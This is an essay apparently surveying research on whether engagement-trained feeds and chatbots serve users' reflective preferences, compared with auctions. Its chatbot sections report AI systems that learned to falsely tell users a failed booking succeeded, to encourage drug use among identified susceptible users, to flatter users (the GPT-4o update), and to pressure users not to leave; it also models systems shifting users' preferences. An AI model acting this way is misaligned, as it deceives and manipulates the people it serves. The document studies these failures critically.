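*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) shows that what an observer can learn about a person's preferences depends on what he assumes about her errors. If he knows only that her average shortfall from the best choices shrinks towards zero as she learns, he can work out her favourite action in each situation but nothing general about how she ranks the rest. If her errors follow the random pattern in the rating formula, he can estimate the strength of all her preferences, though how accurately depends on how often she has faced each situation. The paper acknowledges that real people do not fit that pattern exactly.

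Evidence about how someone reached a decision can also help show what they want. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice holds a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. If she calculated the odds and expected to win, she wants the money. If she took his confidence as a sign that he had a better hand, she wants to lose to him, perhaps to flatter him. Her call alone doesn't show which she wants. A company could ask users for their reasons, although the experiments on arousal suggest that people may not know what influenced them.

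### What it costs users to steer an algorithm

Many users try to correct their feeds, for example by skipping a tempting video to see fewer like it. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) calculates how patient users need to be for this to work. In the paper's model, system 2 decides whether to start on an item and system 1 determines how long the user stays with it.

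One of Shirali's examples is a listener who wants calm music while she works but also loves a singer whose songs distract her. Suppose the singer keeps her listening for 20 songs on average and calm music for 10. An algorithm that maximises listening time will favour the singer unless the listener accepts the singer's music less than half as often as calm music.

Suppose each spell of listening is worth 10 to her if the music is calm and 8 if it is the singer. Other people's habits have tilted the algorithm towards the singer. If she always accepts, she gets 8 each time. If she refuses, she gets nothing now and 10 each time afterwards. When she values each round at γ times the one before, refusing is worthwhile if 10γ > 8, or γ > 0.8. Shirali converts this into a planning horizon of 1/(1 − γ), so here she must look more than five rounds ahead. In general, the horizon must exceed r(b)/(r(b)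 − r(a)), where r(b) is the value of the item she prefers on reflection and r(a) is the value of the tempting one. If the singer were worth 9 to her, she would have to look more than ten rounds ahead.

Less patient users keep accepting the tempting item, and their total loss grows with every round. A button for signalling disinterest would help them, even if using it took some effort. If pressing it took 1 unit of effort, the horizon would fall from 5 rounds to 3.5, because the listener could signal what she wanted without giving up the singer entirely.

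Shirali applies the same reasoning to chatbots, where a student may benefit from a long conversation while an engineer wants a quick answer. But the model assumes that users know what each item is worth to them and have full control over whether to start. People who struggle with impulses may have less control, so those who most need to steer may be least able to. Steering also makes the data harder to interpret, because a refusal no longer shows that the listener dislikes the singer, just as a low early bid on eBay need not mean that the bidder's value is low.

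Recommenders predict each person's tastes partly from the behaviour of similar people, so users can also act together to influence recommendations. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026), in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms and found that 32 had engaged with or avoided content to influence other people's feeds. Some join campaigns to promote creators whose work they think an algorithm suppresses.

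In their model, the recommender keeps only the strongest patterns in everyone's ratings, so a minority with unusual tastes is shown popular items instead of the ones they would like. If enough mainstream users rate a niche item higher, the minority's pattern becomes strong enough for the recommender to keep. If those users raise their ratings too far, the recommender starts to misclassify them as members of the minority.

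Fedorova and colleagues tested the idea by simulating a campaign with data from Goodreads, a site for readers. The campaign improved recommendations for the niche readers it targeted, with little loss of accuracy overall. But it included 80 percent of the readers who mainly liked the 30 most popular books, and few real campaigns could recruit so many. The platform may benefit from such a campaign, since participants engage with more content than they otherwise would. If the platform earns money from engagement, their protest gives it little reason to change the algorithm.

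### Systems that change what people want

A system can also raise its score by changing the user. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories but would want more of them if he came to believe in them. Showing him the first one scores −100, because he judges it by his original preferences, but it also converts him, so each later one scores +100. Over H rounds the total is −100 + 100(H − 1), which is positive when there are three or more rounds. A system trained to maximise the total over that many rounds will therefore convert him. This can happen without anyone intending it, because the system, like a recommender trained on long-run engagement, is rewarded for whatever Bob approves of at the time.

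The same reasoning applies to beliefs and moods. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) suggests that emotional users' clicks may be easier to predict, which would reward a system for making people more emotional. According to the paper, such an incentive requires that the content affect the user's opinions and that the changed opinions affect the system's score. *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026) describes earlier models that meet both conditions. In these models, recommendations tuned for engagement push users towards extreme positions, which raise engagement further.

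One remedy, proposed in *Incentives for Responsiveness*, is to reward the system for the clicks it would have received if the user's opinions had stayed the same. The system would then gain nothing by changing those opinions, though its content could still change them by accident.

Carroll and colleagues point out that a system that serves a user's original preferences will keep supplying conspiracy theories if the user already believes in them. A therapy chatbot trained on a client's first reactions might likewise encourage unhealthy ways of thinking that the client would otherwise have come to question. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either risks undesirable influence or is so cautious that a system following it would often do nothing. Training a system to consider only the near future removes some incentives to influence people but can create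 others.

Not all influence is bad, since teachers and friends change what people want too. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) distinguish preference change in general from permissible change and from manipulation, but the line is hard to draw. Carroll and colleagues show that the numbers in Bob's case can also describe influence that seems welcome if the story around them is different, so we cannot tell which kind it is from the mathematics alone.

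### Are preferences the right target?

If a system can change what people want, even their considered preferences may be an unreliable standard. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject preferences as the basic target for AI systems. They argue that people construct their preferences from deeper values and reasons, cannot always rank their options, and adapt their wishes to their circumstances, including oppressive or addictive ones. More information helps only in part, because informed preferences may also change without becoming more rational.

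They propose that a system should instead meet the standards of its role, and that the people affected should agree on those standards. A good general-purpose assistant would admit its uncertainty about what the user wants, leave hard choices to the user, let the user's values develop without manipulating the user, and refuse to help the user harm others. They argue that developers already do something like this when they ask raters which reply is more helpful or truthful instead of which one the raters would enjoy.

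Considered preferences are still needed alongside role standards. Tan and colleagues accept that preferences are useful evidence and that learned rewards can suit narrow tasks, such as buying groceries, where people can easily weigh price against quality. Choosing between two copies of the same board game is even simpler. An assistant also needs evidence of a user's values to respect them, and a company that defined "good assistance" without consulting informed users could impose its own tastes.

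People can also have preferences about being influenced. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limits on how far a system may shift someone's preferences, both in a single step and in total, from how they would have developed under a baseline such as minimal intervention. Considered preferences could help set those limits, but they are not enough when a user calmly wants to hurt somebody else, or when months with a companion chatbot have changed what a well-informed user wants. A tester then also needs a standard for how the system should behave in its role.

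### How far the auction comparison goes

The main parts of an auction have close counterparts in an AI system that learns from its users.

| Auction | AI system trained on behaviour |
|---|---|
| Bid | Click, viewing time or rating |
| Format, such as a hard or soft close | Interface, such as autoplay or the number of suggestions |
| Revenue | Training signal |
| What the bidder would pay when calm and informed | The user's considered preference |

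Changing an interface can change what users click without changing their tastes, much as changing an auction's closing rule changes when people bid. If each suggested video independently has a 10 percent chance of triggering an impulse, a page of ten has a 65 percent chance of triggering at least one. More suggestions also give system 2 a better selection, so the extra clicks alone do not show whether the user has gained.

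In both settings, a minority can also have a disproportionate effect. In an auction, two overbidders are enough to set the price. In a system trained on total viewing time, someone who watches for four hours a day counts as much as sixteen people who each watch for fifteen minutes.

The comparison with auctions fails on price, because a tester can see that a bidder paid $145 for a game on sale elsewhere for $130 but has no such benchmark for an evening of videos. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, describe a similar problem with restaurant recommendations, which usually ignore the full cost of getting there. A meal worth $30 that takes $20 of time and fuel to reach is a worse choice than one worth $18 that takes $3 to reach, but a system that ranks meals only by enjoyment would recommend the first. An overpriced game can sometimes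 be returned, but the time spent on a disappointing meal can't be recovered.

Most feeds and chatbots also lack a rival bidder, since one person watching a video does not stop anyone else from watching it. The experiments in which a competitor's fast replies raised bids therefore do little to explain why people keep scrolling. The winner's curse still applies, because best-of-n sampling produces it without rivals.

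AI systems can also do things that an ordinary auction cannot. An auction house applies one closing rule to every bidder, while a recommender can find the particular videos that each user struggles to resist. Unlike an auction, which ends, a feed can offer the next item within seconds, so small losses can accumulate before the user has reflected on any of them. A recommender that keeps training on Ruth's clicks may also treat her differently tomorrow, whereas eBay's closing rule stays the same however she bids. A test that finds no harm today would therefore need repeating as the system learns.

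## Evidence from recommendation feeds and chatbots

To judge a feed or a chatbot as one would judge an auction, a tester needs to know what the system learned to increase, which independent standard of welfare to compare it with, and how far the two differ. Feeds and chatbots have no shop price to serve as that standard, so researchers have used others, such as people's ratings of individual posts, the payment they would need to give up an app, and their satisfaction with life. Researchers can reach different conclusions about the same platform depending on which standard they use.

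### Twitter's ranking and its users' ratings

In spring 2023, Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten types of engagement, including replying, retweeting and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared this ranking with a chronological feed. That February, 806 users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts each user followed, mixed the two sets, and asked for every tweet whether the user wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter.

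Overall, higher engagement went with higher satisfaction. Twitter's own experiments had found that its ranking kept people on the site for longer, and users rated its tweets 0.06 standard deviations higher than the chronological ones. This advantage is so small that, if the ratings followed a bell curve, a tweet from the ranking would be rated higher than a chronological one only about 52 percent of the time. With political tweets, users preferred the chronological feed by 0.18 standard deviations, so the ranking's choice would be rated higher only about 45 percent of the time.

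The political tweets that the ranking selected also expressed much more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations, and made readers angrier. Across all the tweets it selected, however, readers felt happier as well as angrier, sadder and more anxious. Strong reactions therefore seem to be a worse guide to what readers want when tweets are political.

Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each user's roughly twenty tweets by the user's own ratings. The result was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's ranking, mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the user's political opponents. It reduced hostility towards the user's own side but hardly changed hostility towards the other side. A user thinking about her feed as a whole might want to hear from opponents even if she would rather skip each of their tweets, so ratings of single tweets are an imperfect guide to her considered preference. The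 re-ranking also drew on very few tweets, about half of which Twitter had already selected for engagement.

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young American adults designed news feeds for imagined people. Their comments suggested that platforms keep using engagement to rank content because it suits their business, not because it reflects what users value. These comments are opinions about feeds and do not measure what the participants themselves lose by using them.

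### Experiments lasting weeks and months

Ratings of twenty tweets cannot show whether a feed makes anyone's life better. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer experiment from the summer of 2023, when Twitter was becoming X. The researchers paid users to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study.

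Engagement rose by 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers moved people from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one. About 82 percent of these people used X at least as much as before, compared with 77 percent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The algorithmic feed was X's default, so they had presumably chosen to leave it, yet they used X more after being moved to it.

Neither switch significantly changed users' well-being, so the extra engagement brought no detectable benefit or harm. Life satisfaction is an insensitive measure here, because health, work and family affect it far more than the order of posts on one site. A feed could waste ten minutes a day without changing it.

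The experiment also showed a weakness in using a chronological feed as the standard. The algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those accounts after it was switched off. A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a person follows, so it may already reflect the algorithm's earlier influence. Turning the algorithm on also moved people's views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations, but turning it off for existing users did not move their views back.

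In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X at once. For six months from September 2024, a browser extension showed 9,386 people their feeds in either the sites' own order or one of five alternatives, which favoured material such as constructive comments, posts likely to appeal to both American parties, and reliable news.

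The new rankings slightly reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties, which was their main purpose. Daily use fell by 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, but rose by 19 seconds on X. Participants reported slightly fewer positive experiences, and their well-being did not change. If engagement ranking had been keeping people on these sites against their wishes, we might have expected the new rankings to reduce their use and improve their experience.

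These results are evidence against the idea that any move away from engagement makes users happier. They do not show that engagement is a good measure of welfare, because none of the five alternatives aimed to give each user what she would want on reflection. The extension also worked only on desktop computers, so participants' phones still showed the ordinary feeds.

### Apps that users would pay to remove

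A person may use an app for good reasons and still wish that nobody had it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, looked for this pattern among American college students who used TikTok and Instagram. They asked more than 1,000 students how much money they would need to deactivate an app for four weeks. They would later draw a price at random and offer it only to students who had asked for that much or less, so an honest answer was the best strategy, as in Vickrey's auction.

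The students also put a value on a deactivation that covered everyone taking part on their campus. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) gives the average amounts.

| Deactivation for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| The user quits alone | Needs $55 | Needs $47 |
| The user quits, and the researchers ask others on campus to quit too | Needs $39 | Needs $37 |
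| Everyone taking part quits (value to current users) | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |
| Everyone taking part quits (value to users and nonusers together) | Would pay $43 | Would pay $9 |

An analyst who saw only the first row would conclude that both apps do their users a lot of good. The other rows show why students stay on apps that many of them would like to be rid of. If we set the value of a campus without TikTok at zero, the average user values the present situation at −$24 and quitting while others stay at −$79, which is $55 worse. She is therefore better off staying, and we don't need impulse or ignorance to explain why she does. The top two bidders in the classroom auction of a $20 bill faced a similar trap, since both would have been better off if the auction had never started.

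Among users who wanted the app gone from their campus, 76 percent of those on Instagram and 40 percent of those on TikTok gave fear of missing out as their main reason for staying. Students did not reject every app they were asked about. Only 5 percent would have preferred a world without a map app, which people can enjoy whether or not their friends use it.

The share of users who feel trapped depends on which question they are asked. Sixty percent of TikTok's users put a negative value on having it on campus for the four weeks, but only 33 percent said they would prefer a world without it. For Instagram, the figures were 46 and 57 percent. Some people may want a month's break from an app without wanting it to disappear. Students may also feel more peer pressure than older users do.

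The experiment shows how training on engagement could go wrong even when users make no mistakes. A system trained on viewing time would count an evening spent on Instagram for fear of missing out as a success. But the experiment did not change either app's algorithm, so it does not show that such training created the trap.

### Training a chatbot on users' approval

Chatbot developers get thumbs-up and thumbs-down marks from users for free. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports simulations of what training on such marks can produce. The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training, and other language models played the users. In each round, the chatbot held conversations, the simulated users approved or disapproved, and training made the kinds of replies they approved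 of more likely.

In one scenario, the chatbot tried to book a trip with a tool that returned an error. Users could not see the error and disliked hearing about it, so the chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had gone through. In another, users talked about temptations such as drug use, and the chatbot learned to encourage them to give in. The chatbot's harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

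At first, every simulated user rewarded such replies, which is unrealistic for people seeking help with a drug habit. The researchers therefore repeated this scenario with only 2 percent of users open to manipulation. The chatbot learned to encourage those users and gave the rest appropriate advice. It told the two groups apart by cues in their background information, even when nothing described the manipulable users as gullible.

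Some invented numbers show why such a small group is enough.

| How the chatbot replies | Approval from the susceptible 2% | Approval from the other 98% | Average approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honestly to everyone | 20% | 70% | 69.0% |
| With encouragement to everyone | 90% | 10% | 11.6% |
| With encouragement only to the susceptible | 90% | 70% | 70.4% |

If the chatbot cannot tell users apart, honesty earns much higher average approval. If it can, harming the susceptible users raises average approval by 1.4 points, which a developer could easily mistake for an ordinary improvement. Published tests for flattery and toxic language did not reveal the problem either. When only 2 percent of users were susceptible, the trained model scored about the same on these tests as the original.

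Auction sellers also profit from a minority, but they need not know who the overbidders are, because overbidders identify themselves by bidding the most. However, it takes two overbidders to push up the price, and if 2 percent of people overbid, only about 1 percent of auctions with eight bidders include at least two. A chatbot that can recognise susceptible users gains from each one separately, however rare they are. Overbidders also make other people pay more or lose the goods, and those people may notice and complain, whereas the chatbot's other users get good advice and have no reason to complain.

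The obvious weakness of these experiments is that the researchers decided what the simulated users would reward. Williams and colleagues cite work by Wen and colleagues, who used real evaluators and found that training on human judgements can teach models to mislead people about factual and programming questions. Evidence from a commercial chatbot came a few months later.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

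On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that its responses were too focused on pleasing users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

For this update, OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and made other changes, including to how the model used its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data probably made the shift worse because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. It called this an early assessment and did not estimate how much each change contributed.

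OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users before the release, and they seemed to like it. Its automated evaluations also looked good, but none of the evaluations it required before a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company went ahead because of the users' response, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April it had enough evidence to change the model's standing instructions. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

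The trial with users could not correct the training signal because both relied on people's immediate approval. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first post on the episode, OpenAI also concluded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The testers' unease was closer to an independent standard, but OpenAI gave the trial more weight.

OpenAI judged the update against its own principles for model behaviour and published no measure of how much worse off users were. The episode supports Williams and colleagues' claim that approval from real users can reward bad replies. It offers little evidence on targeting, because OpenAI described a general change in the model's behaviour. OpenAI did note that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, which could matter for a model that adapts to each user.

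### Flattery, judgement and trust

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often eleven models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. For general requests for advice, human advisers endorsed the user's action in 39 percent of the answers that took a clear position. The models' average was 48 percent higher, which seems to mean percentage points. These figures leave out replies that took no clear position, about 70 percent of the total for a typical model, but the researchers report the same pattern when they count those replies in other ways.

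They also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing only posts where the community had said yes. The models took the poster's side in 51 percent of them. Since the models had to pick one of two verdicts, random guessing would have produced about the same rate. This result alone does not show whether the models were flattering posters or judging poorly. Poor judgement would also lead them to blame posters who had done nothing wrong.

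The experiments on people give better evidence of harm. In one, 800 participants each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those who talked to a sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Two other experiments, in which 1,605 people read a reply to an imagined conflict, found similar but larger effects. Telling them that a person rather than an AI had written the reply made no significant difference.

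In an earlier version of the article, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) also report that participants rated the sycophantic replies 9 percent higher in quality, trusted the model 6 to 9 percent more, and said they were 13 percent more likely to use it again for similar questions. A developer who trained a model on any of these ratings would be rewarding flattery.

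A weakness of the live experiment is that the researchers told the comparison chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The difference between the groups therefore combines the effect of flattery with the effect of blame, and a balanced chatbot might have done better than both. The 9 percent gap in rated quality is surprisingly small, given that one chatbot took people's side and the other condemned them.

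It is also hard to tell which participants in the live experiment were misled, because the researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous conflicts, and some participants may have been right not to apologise. The imagined conflicts had a clearer standard for who was wrong, since the Reddit community had judged against the user, but participants had less at stake.

Many participants apparently did not recognise the flattery, since they described the sycophantic chatbot as objective or fair about as often as the other one. A user who mistakes flattery for an honest opinion has no reason to give it a thumbs-down.

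### Companion apps and the goodbye

Some chatbots offer friendship or romance, and many of their makers earn more when users stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six such apps respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and then said it was leaving. The researchers did this 200 times per app and looked for replies that pressed the user to stay, for example by suggesting that it was too soon to leave or that the companion would suffer if the user left.

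| App | Share of goodbyes met with a manipulative reply |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The researchers emphasise an average of 37 percent, which leaves out Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. Including Flourish lowers the average to 31 percent. Flourish shows that a companion app need not behave this way, but one app cannot establish that the business model makes the difference. The researchers also did not observe how any of the apps had been trained. On several apps, people chat with a wide range of characters, some of which could be written to be clingy, so these replies may not come from training on engagement.

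In records from three chatbots, 12 to 23 percent of conversations included a goodbye, though the share passed half in some of the longest conversations. Users who are already deeply engaged are therefore the most likely to face these replies to goodbyes.

The researchers tested the replies by having 1,161 adults talk to a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. When the companion replied with a polite farewell, people stayed for another 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 messages. When it said that it wanted to tell them one more thing before they left, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Replies that used guilt, pressure or a pretended grab of the arm kept people for 42 to 63 seconds on average.

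Curiosity explained much of the extra engagement after the promise of one more thing, and anger explained some of the extra messages after the other replies. Enjoyment did not explain the increase. In a sample of people who kept writing, 75 percent repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43 percent answered politely, as they might have with a person. A training signal that counted messages would have scored the message "You can't stop me" as a success. However, the participants had said goodbye because the experimenters told them to, so some may have been happy to keep talking.

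These tactics may not be profitable. In a further experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that replies that extended conversations also made people feel more manipulated, more inclined to abandon the app and more likely to criticise it to others. A company that measures only the extra minutes could overlook the customers it loses, as with eBay and its commission.

### How much of this is compulsion

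None of these studies shows compulsion in the clinical sense, which requires a lasting difficulty in stopping. Cheng and colleagues use "dependence" in their title, but they measured trust and whether people expected to use the chatbot again. A person can intend to return to a chatbot she likes without depending on it. De Freitas and colleagues compare the effects of manipulative goodbyes to those of addictive design, but their participants left after less than two minutes on average.

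Some students in Bursztyn and colleagues' experiment said they stayed on apps they wanted gone because of addiction, but more cited fear of missing out. Their answers are closer to regret about a shared situation than to a loss of self-control. The companion chatbot's promise of one more thing seems to exploit users' impulses. Flattery and the false report of a booking depend on what users fail to notice, and self-control can't help people resist an influence they don't know about.

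The favourable evidence on companions is also limited. De Freitas and colleagues cite their own earlier finding that talking to an AI companion can relieve loneliness, mainly because people feel heard. In the week-long study whose conversations they reuse here, participants talked to the companion for 15 minutes a day. This fairly tests moderate use, but it cannot show the effects of talking to a companion for hours every night.

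Heavy chatbot users could be lonelier than light users even if the chatbot was helping them, because lonely people may turn to chatbots more often. A better test than comparing the two groups would take people who already use a chatbot heavily, randomly give half of them a version that lets conversations end, and follow both halves for months. It would record whether people had tried and failed to cut down, and whether they had given up sleep, work or friends to keep talking.

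## Changing auction rules so that bids follow considered preferences

A rule that corrects one cause of overbidding can make another worse. Suppose Ruth values a camera at $100 but enters a sealed bid of $120 because she thinks the extra $20 improves her chances at no cost. An ascending auction would make it easier for her to see the mistake. But if she bids $120 because she hates losing to Samir, a sealed bid would suit her better, since in an ascending auction each of his bids could provoke her to go higher.

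The table matches rules to causes. "Tested" means researchers have tried the rule itself, and "proposed" means the evidence so far concerns only the problem.

| Cause | Rule | Evidence | Who gains or loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misunderstanding the payment rule | Ascending clock | Tested: errors fall by more than half in the laboratory | Bidders gain; sellers lose income from overbids |
| Rivalry and time pressure | Slower clock | Tested: lower bids in ascending auctions | Buyers gain and sellers lose, but perhaps not in Dutch auctions |
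| Attachment and rash jumps in price | Clock that names no leader | Tested: less revenue than open outcry | Buyers gain; sellers lose |
| Winner's curse | Showing when rivals drop out | Tested: little effect on revenue | No clear gain for either side |
| Raising a limit in the heat of the moment | Maximum that the bidder cannot raise | Proposed | Impulsive bidders gain; those who learn something useful lose |
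| Missing a cheaper offer | Fixed price beside the bid button | Partly tested, in the laboratory | Buyers and shops gain; auction sellers lose |
| Overlooking shipping | One total price | Proposed | Buyers gain; sellers with high fees lose |
| Many small overpayments | Spending limit | Proposed | Heavy buyers gain; sellers and platforms lose |
| Errors that buyers never notice | Reports of past overpayment | Proposed | Buyers gain; sellers lose |
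| Regret after winning | Right to withdraw | In force in the European Union; effect on overbidding unclear | Buyers gain; sellers bear the cost of returns |

### Why a rising clock makes the best bid obvious

Many people don't see that they should bid their value in a second-price sealed auction. In the experiment in *Bidder Behaviour in First-, Second- and Third-Price Auctions* (Kagel and Levin, 1993), 67 percent of bids in this format were above the bidder's assigned value and 6 percent were below it. *Information Impact and Allocation Rules in Auctions with Affiliated Private Values* (Levin, Kagel and Harstad, 1987) reports that prices in ascending auctions matched the theory after a short learning period, while prices in second-price sealed auctions stayed too high.

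In 2017 the economist Shengwu Li offered an explanation. An auction is strategy-proof if bidding your value is best whatever the others do. A stricter standard, obvious strategy-proofness, requires that at every point where a bidder could abandon the best plan, the worst result of keeping to it is at least as good as the best result of abandoning it (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026, *Engineering Simplicity*).

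Suppose the price on a rising clock has reached $60, and Ruth plans to leave at $100. If she leaves now, she gains nothing, while keeping to her plan might gain her something and can't lose her money. Once the price passes $100, staying can only lose her money or make no difference. She can see this without thinking about her rivals.

A sealed auction fails the test because the worst Ruth can do by bidding $100 is gain nothing, while the best she can do by bidding $120 is gain $95, if her rival bids $5. To see that $120 is no better, she has to notice that $100 would also have beaten the $5 bid, and then repeat the comparison for every other bid her rival might make.

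Li tested the theory on 144 students in groups of four, with half using sealed bids and half using a clock. In the first five rounds, the second-highest bid missed the second-highest value by an average of $8.04 in the sealed auctions and $3.19 in the clock auctions. In the next five rounds, the errors fell to $4.99 and $1.77. These errors are large, since a winner could expect to make only about $4 if everyone bid correctly. Errors were still smaller in the clock auctions when Li added an unfamiliar random charge to the price, so students' experience of ordinary auctions probably doesn't explain the result.

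Yves Breitmoser and Sebastian Schweighofer-Kodritsch later tested the effects of the clock auction's parts separately. They had some students submit sealed bids and then watch a clock rise, and each bidder dropped out automatically at the price they had entered. After the first three rounds, watching the clock accounted for about half of the clock auction's advantage, and seeing how many rivals remained accounted for almost 40 percent. Deciding live whether to stay, which Li's definition requires, contributed only about 12 percent, which could be due to chance.

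### Keeping the clarity and removing the contest

Live bidding also exposes people to rivals' counterbids and a running countdown. In the experiments by Adam and colleagues described earlier, a faster clock raised bids, mostly when the opponents were human. If people can learn the payment rule just as well by watching, a site could collect sealed maximums over several days and then replay the auction on a slow clock. Bidders would see how the price had formed without having to respond to rivals or beat a deadline. Researchers would still need to test whether this keeps people calm, because arousal from other sources can raise sealed bids too, as it did with the jars of coins.

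One weakness of the evidence in favour of clocks is that experimenters told the students exactly what the prize was worth to them. Ehrhart, Ott and Abele (2015), in *Auction fever: Rising revenue in second-price auction formats*, compared four strategy-proof formats that encouraged a feeling of ownership to different degrees. When bidders were unsure of their values, revenue was higher in the formats that encouraged this feeling more. A control treatment supported their view that giving bidders exact values prevents auction fever in the laboratory. Li's students were therefore unlikely to develop the auction fever that a clock might cause in someone buying a dining set.

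*Why are open ascending auctions popular?* (Offerman, Romagnoli and Ziegler, 2022) studies a case closer to the real conflict. Students in the experiment bid for items of uncertain common value, worth about €25, in three ascending formats with a second-price rule. One format used a clock and showed bidders when each rival dropped out, and another used the same clock but hid the exits. In the third, which imitated a saleroom, bidders named their own prices and the highest bidder provisionally held the item.

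The saleroom format brought in the most revenue, and its prices were the worst guide to what the item was worth. Many students made rash jump bids, raising the price by much more than they needed to. Students whose questionnaire answers suggested a strong attachment to things they own stayed in the bidding too long and earned substantially less. The two clock formats raised similar revenue to each other.

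A slow clock that allows no jump bids and does not show who is leading can therefore avoid much of the conflict between clarity and arousal. Whether to show rivals' exits depends on the goods. Seeing exits made people bid more accurately when values were private. In Offerman and colleagues' common-value auctions, prices were closer to the item's value when exits were hidden, partly because with visible exits some bidders with low estimates stayed in out of spite and misled the others.

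Explaining the payment rule would be easier than changing the format, but it may not help people. In 2023, Yannai Gonczarowski and colleagues tried a description of the second-price rule that had no reliable effect on how people bid. An explanation can also be wrong. According to *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (2024), Google told advertisers that bidding their value was the best strategy in its advertising auction and that the design would remove "that feeling you've paid too much". The auction was a variant of Vickrey's in which bidding one's value is not always best.

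### Maximums, prices and limits

An auction site could let bidders lock their maximum bid in advance. eBay already accepts a maximum, but buyers can raise it until the auction closes, and many do. A lock would protect a bidder whose first figure was the better one, but it would also stop her from responding to something she learned later. People who don't foresee that they will lose control would have no reason to choose the lock. Asking everyone to choose between a locked and an open maximum would at least make them consider it.

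Entering a maximum early also exposes the bidder to shill bidding. Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof, held in its *Urteil vom 24. August 2016* (2016) that a seller's bid on their own eBay item from a second account is void, and that genuine bidders do not have to beat it. The ruling helps only buyers who discover the seller's bid.

**Auction sites could show the fixed price beside each request to bid again.** Lee and Malmendier's finding on nearby listings suggests that this would help, although in at least one laboratory experiment bidders who knew the fixed price still bid above it. The price shown should be the lowest available for the same item in the same condition, including delivery, because an inflated price could push bids up. The penny auction site BigDeal, for example, set list prices well above Amazon's.

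Hossain and Morgan's experiment tested the problem but not the remedy, which would be to have people bid totals that include shipping. The site would subtract the shipping fee from a buyer's maximum before bidding for her, so the seller would have little reason to inflate the fee.

Adam and colleagues found that slower clocks lowered bids in ascending auctions, but a slower clock might cost buyers money in a Dutch auction. Slowing an ascending auction also gives the leading bidder more time to grow attached to the item, so a long countdown probably works better if nobody knows who is ahead.

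**Spending limits** suit fast auctions in which each loss is small, such as an evening of $4 overpayments on trading cards. A limit of $100 an evening would cap the total loss but wouldn't make any single price fairer. In a penny auction, the limit would have to include money spent on losing bids. BigDeal's cap of ten wins in 30 days did not protect people who kept losing. A user could set her own limit when she opens an account and wait a day before any increase takes effect, so she could change her mind, but not in the middle of an auction.

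**Feedback on past overpayment.** Li's students saw the result of every round, and their errors in sealed auctions fell by more than a third. But feedback helped very few of the students who made offers for a company in the winner's-curse experiment. Feedback probably works best when the mistake is easy to see. A site could tell a buyer that she paid $145 for a game while another seller was offering it for $130, though it would have to match items carefully. For goods of uncertain value, it should report average results over many purchases, since one bad purchase may be bad luck.

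### The right to change one's mind

A cooling-off right lets buyers make the final decision after the excitement has passed. Under the European Union's *Directive 2011/83/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011), known as the Consumer Rights Directive, consumers usually have 14 days to withdraw from an online purchase without giving a reason. Purchases at a public auction are an exception. ECC Belgium's *Buying from an online platform* explains that an auction counts as public only if consumers can attend in person. Someone who bids from home in a saleroom's auction therefore has no right to withdraw if she could have attended. The exception does not cover an ordinary eBay auction, because consumers cannot attend it in person.

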